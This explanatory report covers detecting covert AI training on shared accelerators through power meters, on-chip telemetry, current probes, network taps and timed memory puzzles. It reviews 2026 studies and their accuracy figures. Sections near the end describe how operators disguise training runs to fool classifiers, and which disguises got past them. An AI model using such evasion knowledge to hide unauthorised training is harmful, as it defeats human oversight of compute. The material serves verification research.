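# Inferring What Shared AI Hardware Is Doing from Indirect Measurements

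## What the overseer needs to find out

AI developers train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Training creates or changes a model. Serving, also called inference, uses a finished model to answer requests. Both run on the same chips in the same data centres, so counting the chips in a building does not show which is happening. Researchers have asked whether someone who cannot rely on software records could tell from physical side effects, chiefly the chips' power draw. Most of the experimental evidence comes from 2026 preprints, and most of it concerns single chips or simulated facilities.

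Suppose four companies rent accelerators from one cloud provider, and each has told the provider that it serves a language model to its own users. Three do exactly that, and the fourth may be using part of its share to train a new model. All four keep their chips busy and pay their bills. The provider is the overseer, the party that checks how others use the hardware. The companies are its tenants, and the serving they have announced is the declared work. A government inspector might instead suspect the provider itself. The inspector would then be the overseer, and the suspect would be the operator, the party that runs the hardware and controls its software.

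### What counts as unauthorised

Training can break a provider's terms of service, the conditions of a licence or an agreement between states. In practice, how much of the machine the suspect controls matters more to the overseer than which of these rules the training breaks. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish two cases on this basis. A tenant controls its own programs, but not the host's operating system or the hardware. A hardware operator controls all the software, including the software that produces the records an inspector would ask for.

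A tenant may be evading a law as well as a contract. If the law requires a report above a certain amount of training, a developer could split one run across several providers so that none of them sees enough to report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) advises overseers to make the worst-case assumption that a provider's many customers may all be working for a single actor.

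The idea of checking such rules through the hardware owes much to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which covers both governments enforcing rules at home and countries verifying each other's compliance. It proposes that firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Developers would keep records good enough to prove how the weights were produced, and authorities would track chips so that nobody could amass an unrecorded stock. Shavit saw no straightforward way at the time to tell training from other jobs by watching the chip, and much of the later work on power and telemetry is an attempt to find one.

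No current law or agreement appears to require measurements of this kind. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the position in the EU, the US and the UK in April 2026. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The UK relies on evaluations that developers agree to. Where compute figures are used, developers supply them, and Ansari found no independent technical check on them in any of the three jurisdictions.

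The US administration has a voluntary accord with six AI companies. In early December 2026, the parties set dates for an external auditor, internal controls and a review by a board committee. None of the milestones in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* involves measuring hardware. For now, the overseer is still either a cloud provider enforcing its own terms or a hypothetical inspector.

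### Why not read the logs?

Sometimes the logs do not exist. Cloud providers already keep billing data on chip-hours, power and network use, which Ansari considers the most readily available source of information. But each provider's records cover only its own customers and exclude hardware that a developer owns outright.

Logs can also be false. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that software the operator controls reads the chip's built-in sensors. The operator could invent readings, or replay those of an authorised job while running a different one. Rahman and Tajdari, whose method depends on these readings, accept that their results hold against a hardware operator only if hardware protections stop the operator from altering or injecting data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert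 Compute?*, say that such tamper-resistant protections do not yet exist.

People may also be unwilling to hand over an honest, complete log, because it would expose the model, the training data and the settings of the run. Physical readings reveal much less of this information, but Gargiulo and Kulp list attacks that recovered the architecture and even the weights of neural networks from physical emissions.

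Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each company log every workload with its GPU-hours and purpose. They argue that the baseline version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

### What training does to a chip, and what serving does

Training repeats one cycle, the training step, many times. Each step starts with the forward pass, in which the chip feeds a batch of examples through the model's layers and compares the output with the desired one. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes gradients, which measure how a change in each weight would affect the error. Both passes consist mainly of large matrix multiplications, so the speed of the arithmetic units limits how fast they run. The backward pass needs about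 twice as many operations as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari treat this as a physical constraint on anyone hiding a training run, since the operations use energy whatever the software reports.

If the run spans many accelerators, each has processed its own share of the examples, and they must now combine their gradients. The network limits the speed of this exchange, so the arithmetic units mostly wait. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for power supplies that smooth out the resulting swings, gives the fall in power as 80% within milliseconds for an NVIDIA H100. A job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled the strain that training puts on electricity grids, with a high-power phase that fills 55–80% of each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in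 Datacentre Power*, reuse that model, and with its parameter values the typical drop is only about 30% of the training load's peak. Either way, power rises and falls with each training step, roughly once a second in the model. The number of steps per second is called the step frequency.

In the last step, the optimiser update, the chip changes the weights. This takes little arithmetic per weight, but the chip must read and write a great many weights. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore expect the update to be limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between the memory and the arithmetic units. They recorded a single NVIDIA H200, so there was no exchange between chips, and the update's brief, deep dip in power did more than anything else to make training recognisable.

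Serving has no backward pass and no optimiser update. It consists of prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt, and decode, in which it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) identified arithmetic as the bottleneck in prefill and memory bandwidth as the bottleneck in decode. The difference comes down to how often the chip can reuse a weight once it has fetched it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) makes this precise with the roofline model, in which the highest speed a job can reach is

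min(P_peak, B × I)

Here P_peak is the chip's top arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth and I is the number of operations the job performs per byte fetched. A chip that can perform 300 trillion operations a second and fetch 2 trillion bytes a second needs 150 operations per byte to stay fully busy. When it decodes for a single user, each two-byte weight is used for one multiplication and one addition, or about one operation per byte, so the chip runs at less than 1% of its top speed. In prefill, each weight is used for every token of the prompt, so a long prompt can keep the arithmetic units busy. Decoding for many users at once also lets the chip use each weight more than once per fetch. But each user's text has its own cache of earlier tokens, so the attention layers, which read that cache, are still limited by memory bandwidth however large the batch.

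No single phase is enough to identify training. Prefill is a forward pass, so it should load the chip much as the forward pass of training does, and optimiser updates and decode both wait for memory. Training can be distinguished because its phases repeat in the same order at nearly regular intervals, whereas the timing of serving depends on when users send requests and how long the answers are. In Kimpson and colleagues' model of a serving facility, the mix of requests changes at every decode step, so no single frequency stands out. They based the form of the model on how serving software schedules its work, but they chose the amplitudes themselves and had no measurements from a real facility to check them against.

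### Two hypotheses and two ways to be wrong

Kimpson and colleagues frame the overseer's task as a test between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, H0, the facility runs its declared work, while under the alternative, H1, a training run has replaced the declared serving. H0 can include some training. In their simulation, small training and fine-tuning jobs account for a tenth of the AI workload's peak power under both hypotheses, and the overseer does not object to them.

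A detector scores each stretch of measurements and flags those that score above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of stretches containing training that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of stretches of permitted work that it flags. A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything catches all training. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates, and the right threshold depends on the overseer. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to tolerate more false alarms than a cloud provider, which has legitimate customers to keep. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, an overseer who tests a power reading every five minutes will get about three false alarms a day from a facility that does only permitted work.

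Both figures also depend on what counts as one observation. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, counts a five-second window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimiser update, a definition he takes from Gargiulo and Kulp. His detection rates exclude windows that contain only part of a training step. The same percentage in two studies can therefore measure rather different things.

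### From the trace back to the work

Engineers have measured the power draw of many known workloads, mostly with the cooperation of whoever ran them. The overseer has to go the other way, from a power trace to an unknown workload, and this is harder because different workloads can leave the same trace. Kimpson and colleagues, in their paper on covert compute, show why with a simple equation:

P(t) = r(t) × F(t) + P₀(t)

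P is the power at time t, F is the number of operations per second, P₀ is the power used for everything other than computation, such as idle draw and cooling, and r is the energy each operation uses. If r and P₀ were known constants, the overseer could calculate F as (P − P₀)/r. But r changes with the values being multiplied, the number format, where the data are stored and the supply voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a power meter outside the chip does not measure any of them. For example, computation draws 200 watts whether the chip performs 100 trillion operations per second at 2 picojoules each or 200 trillion at 1 picojoule each. The operator can also change P₀ through the fans and idle states.

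The kind of work is also ambiguous. A facility's power meter can pick up a regular cycle, but Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that jobs other than training can set off their detector if they have a similar cycle.

The overseer only has to judge whether the declared work could have produced the trace, which is somewhat easier than reconstructing the whole workload from it. A specific declaration also helps by ruling out many of the alternatives.

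### Is it training, is it the declared work, and how much ran?

Researchers answer these separate questions by different methods. To recognise training, Rahman and Tajdari, and Gargiulo and Kulp, recorded labelled examples of training and other work and fitted a classifier to them. A provider can use such a classifier without knowing what its tenants claim to be doing. But the examples have to include disguised training, and the overseer can only supply disguises that somebody has thought of.

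An overseer who has a declaration can instead record the permitted work in advance and flag whatever departs from the recordings. This requires no examples of training. Kimpson notes that it is also harder to evade, because a cheat has to make the workload resemble one particular job rather than merely look unlike training. But an alarm means only that something other than the declared work is running. For example, a tenant who declared model serving and switched to rendering video would set it off.

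The amount of computation matters most when the rule sets a numerical threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 operations. The overseer then works from the energy used and doesn't need to identify the type of job. A developer licensed for one training run might let it go on for three times as long as declared. From minute to minute the run would look like the declared work, so only a count of the total operations would reveal the excess. The total is less useful for the fourth tenant in the cloud provider's building, because a small training job run alongside ordinary serving barely changes it. The provider would have to detect the training itself.

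## Choosing what to measure and where

A cloud provider can read the chips' built-in sensors without asking its tenants. An inspector who does not trust the provider needs either a separate instrument or a test that is hard for the provider to fake. Both have to decide how often to measure and where, anywhere from the chip to the site's electricity supply.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, place such measurements in a wider scheme for overseeing projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Drawing on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, they describe six layers of verification:

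- security features built into the chips, which would let a chip keep a trustworthy log of its own work
- network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange
- analogue sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The layers are largely independent, so a cheat who defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The three that rely on people could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that the technical ones could still be circumvented until research and engineering have made substantial progress. In their scheme, the power meter is used only to estimate how much computing a site did in total, and the overseer checks whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. The 2026 experiments use sensors for a more demanding task, identifying the kind of work directly.

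| Channel | What it reads | How often | Who controls the reading | Fitting it to an existing site | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip telemetry | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, activity, traffic to the host | Typically once a second; NVIDIA's power value changes about 10 times a second | Whoever runs the host | Already present | Brief events; falsified readings |
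| Timing and memory tests | How long the chip takes to solve a puzzle | Continuously, or at random intervals of up to two minutes | The overseer sets and times the puzzle; the operator's chip solves it | Software only | What the competing job is; which of several identical chips answered |
| Current probe | Current in one accelerator's supply cable | 200,000 to 10 million times a second | The overseer, if someone guards the probe | Clamps on, one per accelerator | Steady current, and therefore energy; all other chips |
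| Facility meter | Total power of a rack or site | About 10 times a second | The overseer, if the meter is tamper-proof | Clamps onto an input cable | Which chip did the work; small jobs; rhythms that the power supply smooths out |
| Network tap | All data crossing a boundary | Continuously | The overseer's device, with the operator checking its output | Possible in principle, still at the design stage | Work that sends nothing across the boundary |
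| Electromagnetic sensor | Fields that chips and cables radiate | Up to millions of times a second | The overseer | May need no contact with the chip | Which of many neighbouring chips produced the signal |
| Heat sensor | Temperature | Every few seconds is enough | The overseer, if outside the chip | Simple | Anything as quick as a training step |

### From the chip's own sensors to the site's meter

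Rahman and Tajdari poll nine on-chip readings once a second. These readings are available on every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation, and polling them does not measurably slow the job. The chips also have more detailed counters, but reading them with the profiling tool adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours.

Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop machine and compared the power that the chip reported with the reading of a household smart plug. An inspector could try something similar at a data centre, since the power that all the chips report, plus the power used by cooling and other equipment, has to match the facility meter. This might expose an operator who invented a lower total, but not one who swapped the readings of two chips.

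The current probe does not rely on the operator's software. In Kimpson's set-up, the overseer owns the probe and the operator cannot touch it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously to meet this condition. Neither their probe nor Kimpson's responds to current that changes more slowly than 34 times a second. A training rhythm of one step per second still shows up, because the fast fluctuations in the current grow and shrink with the load. These probes can therefore help to recognise a job, but they cannot show how much energy it used, because they miss the average current and neither set-up records the voltage.

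Kimpson and colleagues chose the facility meter because they think real agreements will rarely give inspectors access to individual boards. One meter covers a whole rack or building, but it samples about a millionth as often as the fastest probe. It also records only the total for everything behind it, so a small job can be undetectable among large ones. The equipment between the chips and the meter can weaken the signal further. Power supplies that smooth out swings, such as EasyRider, would do this even if operators weren't trying to hide anything.

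Electromagnetic sensors are a less developed option. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used magnetic leakage to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining on GPUs, and electromagnetic emissions to detect abnormal programs on small embedded devices. In a hall with thousands of chips, the overseer would have to separate many overlapping signals. Temperature is less informative because a chip and its cooler take time to warm up and cool down, which blurs a one-second rhythm. It shows roughly how hard a chip is working and little else.

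### How many readings a second

Suppose a training run completes one step per second, drawing 700 watts for the first 0.6 seconds of each step and 500 watts for the rest. A meter that takes one instantaneous reading per second always samples the same point in the step. Its readings are therefore all 700 or all 500, and the load looks steady.

At two readings a second, the result depends on when the meter starts. Readings taken 0.2 and 0.7 seconds into each step alternate between 700 and 500, so the rhythm is easy to see. If the readings fall at 0.05 and 0.55 seconds instead, they are all 700 and the rhythm doesn't show. At ten readings a second, about six in each step are 700 and four are 500 whenever the meter starts, so the overseer can see the length of the step and roughly its shape.

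The general rule is the Nyquist limit. A meter that takes f_s readings a second can only represent rhythms slower than f_s/2 correctly. A faster rhythm of frequency f appears at a false, lower frequency,

f_false = |f − k × f_s|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. This is called aliasing. For example, a run with 0.9 steps per second, read once a second, appears as a slow cycle lasting ten seconds, and so does a run with 1.1 steps per second.

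In Kimpson and colleagues' model, training runs complete between 0.5 and 1.5 steps per second. A meter would need to take more than three readings per second to measure every step frequency in this range correctly. Their detector still works with two, probably because a regular rhythm usually still looks regular when slow sampling makes it appear at a false frequency. The overseer then learns that there is a rhythm but may get the step frequency wrong.

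Many meters report an average over some period instead of an instantaneous value, which weakens the signal in another way. If the meter averages over τ seconds, the share of a rhythm's swing that survives is

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When a workload runs one step per second, averaging measurements over 0.1 seconds keeps 98% of the swing, and averaging over half a second keeps 64%. Averaging over a full second removes the swing, because every average covers exactly one step. Taking one-second averages more often does not recover it.

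On-chip power readings update slowly and have typically been averages. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs by switching a load on and off rapidly and timing how long each reported value stayed the same. The value typically changed every 20 milliseconds on a V100 and every 101 milliseconds on an A100, so software that reads an A100's power 100 times a second will mostly get repeated values. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes an open-source external meter, reports that NVIDIA GPUs refresh their readings about 10 times a second and that chip makers' software has typically returned averages. NVIDIA introduced instantaneous readings with a driver update in May 2023. Ten instantaneous values a second are enough to track a one-second training step, but not events within the step that last a few hundredths of a second.

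Aliasing can affect fast instruments too. Kimpson took about 200,000 readings a second from a probe that responds to frequencies up to 30 megahertz, without filtering out those above the 100-kilohertz limit. During training, the false signals added at most 0.32% to the variance of the recording, but when the chip was idle, they could be up to 13 times as strong as the genuine signal. An idle chip's current fluctuates little, so high-frequency noise makes up more of what the probe picks up.

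### Recording the traffic and re-running samples of it

Power readings support an inference about the kind of work. A network tap provides a record of data that went into and came out of it, which an overseer can use to check exactly what ran. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system of this kind for rival states. The document is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and Cankaya invites experts to point out what it gets wrong. The system would work as follows:

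1. Taps copy all traffic in and out of a group of accelerators, which might number a few hundred.
2. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can practically recover the data.
3. The overseer receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data, with a list saying which job each part belongs to.
4. Later, the overseer picks hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the facility.
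5. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the declared computation and compare the results. In the default case, they report only whether there was a problem.

The operator fails outright if the data are missing or do not match their hash. If a re-run gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for finding out which.

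Random checks can be sparse because the overseer needs to find only one false record to detect cheating. If a fraction q of the records is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 1% of records false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding one. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a false record.

Kimpson and colleagues prefer power meters partly because, in their view, network taps require trust in hardware under the operator's control. Cankaya's design is meant to remove that need. The operator, the overseer and a third party would each supply their own computers for the re-runs, and nothing would leave the isolated environment until the computers' results agreed. Both sides would have to inspect only simple analogue parts, such as glass splitters that duplicate the light in a fibre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted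 Processors* (2026) develops the tap along these lines. Its design places a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world, but leaves the re-running and the search for secret communication devices to others.

Cankaya wants to build the system from existing components, in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. Engineers still need to find out how much traffic the taps would have to handle and whether splitting the light is practical on the fastest links.

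The more serious difficulty for detecting hidden training is that taps record only what crosses the boundary. In a large training run, most of the traffic is gradients passing between accelerators. If the accelerators are all inside the boundary, a tap at the edge will record the training data coming in and perhaps the finished model going out, but none of the gradients. To monitor training, Cankaya would either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or also tap the internal links, which carry far more data. A power meter would help here, since it could show that the chips were busy when the records accounted for little work.

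Cankaya thinks that measuring total operations or the split between training and serving is not enough to tell whether a state is keeping an agreement, so the evidence should identify every pass through a model. He wants this much detail because he has in mind rules such as a ban on using approved models for fraud, which a power meter could not check. A rule against unauthorised training requires less evidence, and an overseer enforcing only that rule may not need to record every request.

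### Puzzles for the chip to solve

Cankaya also suggests memory challenges as an optional addition to the taps. In a memory challenge, the overseer asks a machine about data it should be holding and times the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested one such challenge and three timed puzzles on NVIDIA's T4 and H100 chips. In the hardest of the four settings they describe, the operator may have tampered with both the host and the GPU. The overseer then can't rely on the chip's own reports, but can still observe that a puzzle takes longer when another job is using the chip.

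The first puzzle is a proof of work. The chip tries one input x after another until it finds one whose hash H(x) is below a target. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chip needs 1/p attempts on average. The second is a long chain of squarings in which each step depends on the result of the previous one, so extra parallel hardware does not speed it up. The third uses multiplications of 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, which occupy the same arithmetic units as AI work. For all three, the overseer averages the response times over many rounds and accepts the chip if the average is at most 1/λ_min, where λ_min is the lowest acceptable rate of answers.

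In the memory challenge, the overseer fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a fresh random number, and the chip has to compute a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If another job has pushed the data to the host's memory, the chip has to fetch it over a slower link, which adds a delay of roughly the amount of data divided by the link's speed.

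On the T4, a language model that filled 9 gigabytes of memory delayed the proof of work more than one that filled 2 gigabytes. On the H100, larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle. The memory challenge gave the clearest result. Across 550 measurements, answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the host's memory. When Monfared and colleagues ran a model with 72 billion parameters, too large for the chip, part of the test data spilled into the host's memory and the delay appeared.

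They also measured the tests' overhead during ten minutes of normal language-model work. The three puzzles, which ran continuously, used extra power and memory, and the proof of work and the squarings noticeably slowed the model. The memory challenge, which ran at random intervals of up to two minutes, used almost no power and hardly affected speed. But its data occupy 60 gigabytes the whole time, which would leave a tenant only 20 on an 80-gigabyte H100. The challenge therefore suits chips that should be idle or running something small, and would be a poor way to monitor a tenant who is entitled to serve a large model.

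The tests need less trust than on-chip telemetry, but they do need some. The overseer must have its own clock, random numbers that the operator cannot predict, and reference times from a chip that was doing nothing else. It must also be sure which chip answered. Monfared and colleagues can identify the model of a GPU from small rounding differences in its arithmetic, but they cannot tell two GPUs of the same model apart. They accept that an identical GPU might do the work instead. In a data centre with thousands of identical chips, this leaves a dishonest operator plenty of room.​

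## Recognising training on one accelerator

The overseer has to decide whether a recording from a chip shows training. Most researchers have used supervised classification, which means fitting a classifier to labelled recordings of known jobs.

The method predates concern about AI training. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) wanted to detect misuse of supercomputers, such as when researchers mined digital currency on a US National Science Foundation machine. They ran scientific benchmark programs 50 times each on a rack of 36 computers and measured the current it drew. Of the ten programs that ran for long enough, their classifier recognised three without error and three more fairly reliably. It did badly on programs whose current had no distinctive pattern, and identified only 3% of the recordings of one such program. It could recognise only programs it had been trained on,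 and Copos and Peisert did not consider users who try to hide what they run. Both limitations matter more for an overseer looking for a secret training run.

### From a recording to thirty numbers

Gargiulo and Kulp built their classifier from recordings of one NVIDIA H200. They used 17 open-weight language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and recorded each model doing inference and three kinds of training:

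- full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights
- low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights
- gradient accumulation, in which the chip adds up the gradients from several batches before it updates the weights

Each combination ran ten times, with the model reloaded for each run to keep leftover state from affecting the result. This gave 510 recordings of training and 170 of inference. Another 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, Fourier transforms and an idle chip, for a total of 930.

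Each recording is a single five-second window of about 50 million readings. Gargiulo and Kulp reduced these to 30 summary numbers, called features. Fourteen give the share of the signal's power in different frequency bands, from 20 hertz to 8 megahertz, and eight more describe the overall shape of the spectrum. The other eight come from the envelope, which is the average strength of the current fluctuations in each two-millisecond slice. They include how much of the window is quiet and how strongly the envelope repeats. To measure repetition, the program compares the envelope with a delayed copy of itself. The match is closest when the delay equals the length of one cycle, such as a training step.

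None of the features depends on the absolute size of the current. A classifier that relied on size might learn to treat any heavy load as training, and would then flag tenants serving a large model at full capacity.

### How a random forest decides

Gargiulo and Kulp used a random forest, as Copos and Peisert had done. A forest consists of many decision trees, and each tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, such as whether more than a tenth of the window is quiet. At each point, the algorithm that grows the tree tries many possible tests and keeps the one that best separates the labels. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

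G = 1 − Σ p_k²

where p_k is the share of recordings in the group that have label k. Suppose a group contains five recordings of training and five of inference, so G is 0.5. A test for a sharp dip in the current sends four of the inference recordings one way, and the remaining one goes the other way with all five training recordings. The first group now has an impurity of 0 and the second has 0.28. Weighted by size, the average has fallen from 0.5 to 0.17, so this is a useful test.

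A single decision tree tends to learn chance patterns in its training examples. A random forest reduces this problem by training each tree on a different random selection of recordings and features, then having the trees vote on the label. On Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry data, a random forest of 400 trees was 98.2% accurate, and XGBoost, another tree-based method, was 98.1% accurate. Logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted features, reached only 89.8%, so much of the information seems to lie in combinations of features.

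Both studies use one forest to separate AI from non-AI work, then a second to separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari explain why a single forest with three labels could mislabel a recording. If 30% of its votes went to training, 30% to inference and 40% to non-AI work, it would label the recording non-AI, even though 60% of the votes were for AI work.

### Testing on models the forest has not seen

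Different recordings of the same model look very similar. With a fixed batch size, a training step takes about the same time on every run, so a forest could learn to recognise a particular model's training by its rate of repetition. If the test included other recordings of that model, the forest would do well without having learned much about training in general. A provider whose tenant is secretly training a new model has no recordings of that model to train the forest on.

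Gargiulo and Kulp therefore kept all recordings of a model together when they split the data. They divided the recordings into five groups, fitted the forest to four of them and tested it on the fifth, then rotated until they had tested on every group. They repeated this eight times with different splits and random seeds and averaged the results.

The classifier gave the right label to 97% of recordings. Since 510 of the 930 show training, a program that always answered "training" would get 55%. To take account of these unequal numbers, Gargiulo and Kulp also report a macro-averaged F1 score. For each label,

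F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of recordings given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of recordings deserving the label that receive it. For training, recall is the detection rate. The macro average counts all three labels equally. The program that always answers "training" would score 0.24, and the forest scored 0.955. That is slightly below its accuracy, which suggests that it did less well on inference or non-AI work than on training.

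The inference recordings used the same batch size and text length as the full fine-tuning, so the two differed mainly in the backward pass and the optimiser update. The update's dip is the clearest mark of training, and its signal is also weighted towards low frequencies.

An overseer could see this with a slower instrument. Almost all the signal lies below 20 kilohertz, and the phases differ most below 200 hertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%.

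### What slow telemetry adds, and what its 98.2% means

Rahman and Tajdari tested a much slower channel on a wider range of hardware. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, taking nine on-chip readings once a second. The runs included language models, image classifiers, scientific simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. From each window of readings, they computed 166 features. Most are summary statistics, such as averages and ranges, and others describe changes over time, such as how memory use rises at the start of a job.

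At this rate, a five-second window contains only five readings, too few to follow training steps that last about a second. Yet the classifier was almost as accurate with five-second windows as with 30-second ones. It must be using coarser properties, such as the level and steadiness of power and memory use.

Measurement levels alone would not be enough to recognise training. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 settings for work other than training, mostly inference with image and language models. In 101 of them, the number of operations per byte fell within the range that training covers. This is one reason they also use features that describe change over time.

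Rahman and Tajdari's best-known result is an accuracy of 98.2%, which later papers describe differently. Gargiulo and Kulp present it as an average over 20 kinds of disguise, each tested on a classifier that had not been trained on it. Kimpson and colleagues contrast it with the lower figures for disguised training, which makes it look like a result for undisguised work. Rahman and Tajdari themselves also introduce it as a non-adversarial baseline.

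The 98.2% is the share of 30-second windows that the classifier correctly labelled as training or not training, across disguised and undisguised work on all nine types of GPU. The paper's other numbers support this reading. The test used 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all of the 421 runs of disguised training. The average over unseen disguises is a separate, lower result.

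Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on windows from runs it had not seen. They kept all windows from a run together because successive windows overlap by half, so a test window could otherwise have shared half its readings with one used for fitting. But they did not keep all runs of a workload together, and each workload had about nine, so the classifier could have learned from other runs of the same workload. The 98.2% therefore comes from an easier test than Gargiulo and Kulp's 97%. In a more comparable test, which left out one undisguised workload at a time, Rahman and Tajdari's average was 97.6%.

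The 98.2% figure reflects a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. The false-alarm rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's 100% accuracy on new undisguised runs, because all the permitted work was undisguised. One possible explanation is that fitting the classifier to disguised training also makes it flag more permitted work. In that case, protecting against disguises would cause extra false alarms, and how many an overseer can tolerate depends on how rare hidden training is.

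In the study's strongest result, Rahman and Tajdari fitted the classifier to eight of the nine types of GPU, and it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth, whichever type they left out. Classifiers fitted to only one type transferred much less well, and those fitted to consumer GPUs often got fewer than half the windows from data-centre GPUs right. An overseer therefore needs examples from several kinds of chip, but perhaps not from every kind it monitors.

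*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tested whether different models produce similar power readings. Its verifier learned only from readings of Llama training runs on a single GPU, then measured how far other recordings were from those examples. Training runs of Qwen, a different family of language models, were close to the Llama runs. Inference was further away, but so was the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier. BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words, was near the boundary.

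This approach needs no examples of permitted work, and it could help to confirm that a declared language-model run really is one. It is less suited to finding hidden training in general. If the overseer draws the boundary tightly around Llama, image-model training falls outside it, but a wider boundary may also include inference.

### When the operator disguises the run

A classifier fitted only to undisguised work can be easy to fool. Rahman and Tajdari developed disguises over five rounds and refitted their classifier after each round. Before it was fitted to any disguised work, the classifier missed one kind of disguise completely. Once it had been fitted to examples of a disguise, it detected every new run that used that disguise. The important test is therefore how well it detects disguises it has not been fitted to.

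| What the classifier had not seen | On-chip telemetry (Rahman and Tajdari) | Supply current (Gargiulo and Kulp) |
|---|---|---|
| A new workload or model, undisguised | 97.6% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
| A new kind of disguise | 95.2% detected on average over 18 kinds; 87% and 43% for two kinds tailored to the classifier | 99–100% detected for three kinds; 48–88% for the fourth |
| A new model with a known kind of disguise | Not tested separately | 100% detected for three kinds; 86–100% for the fourth |

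For the two tailored disguises, Rahman and Tajdari assumed that the evader could inspect an earlier version of the classifier, as if a developer had stolen it from the regulator. Including these two disguises lowers the average over all 20 kinds to 92.2%. Five of the 20 stayed below 90%.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 680 further recordings of the same 17 models, using four disguises. The 48–88% range for the hardest disguise is a 95% confidence interval, and it is wide because some models were much easier to recognise than others. The classifier did worse on new disguises than on new models.

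To catch the hardest disguise, they added a second test that looks directly for the optimiser update. The forest's features summarise all five seconds, so an event lasting a few hundredths of a second hardly changes them. The second test instead finds the deepest dip in the envelope and calculates

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average / median)

If the envelope has a median of 10 and falls to 4 during the update, the depth is 0.6. When the dip is deep enough and most of its power lies at low frequencies, the test changes the label from inference to training. The frequency condition is meant to exclude moments when the chip is merely idle. With this addition, the detection rate for the hardest disguise rose to 98–100%.

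Gargiulo and Kulp chose the threshold so that the second test would not relabel any of their genuine inference or non-AI recordings, which guaranteed no new false alarms on those recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others, the second test did add some false alarms. They also designed the test after seeing which disguise got past the forest, so their results do not show how the detector would handle a fifth disguise.

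The 43% for telemetry and the 48–88% for supply current do not establish that the faster probe is harder to fool, although Gargiulo and Kulp suggest it is. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, the evader had studied the classifier, while Gargiulo and Kulp did not tune their disguises against their classifier. The two studies also used different hardware and window lengths. A fair comparison would need both instruments to record the same disguised runs.

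On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report training throughput, the disguises reduced it by 28–69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. At those rates, a ten-day run would take between 14 and 33 days. The hardest disguise also restricts what the training can change in the model, a drawback that throughput doesn't measure.

Some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguises kept the host's processor busy, which made them visible outside the GPU. In desktop tests of these disguises, the computer drew 180–230 watts beyond the GPU's reported power, compared with 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. An overseer with a power meter as well as telemetry could notice the difference.

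### Large runs and real servers

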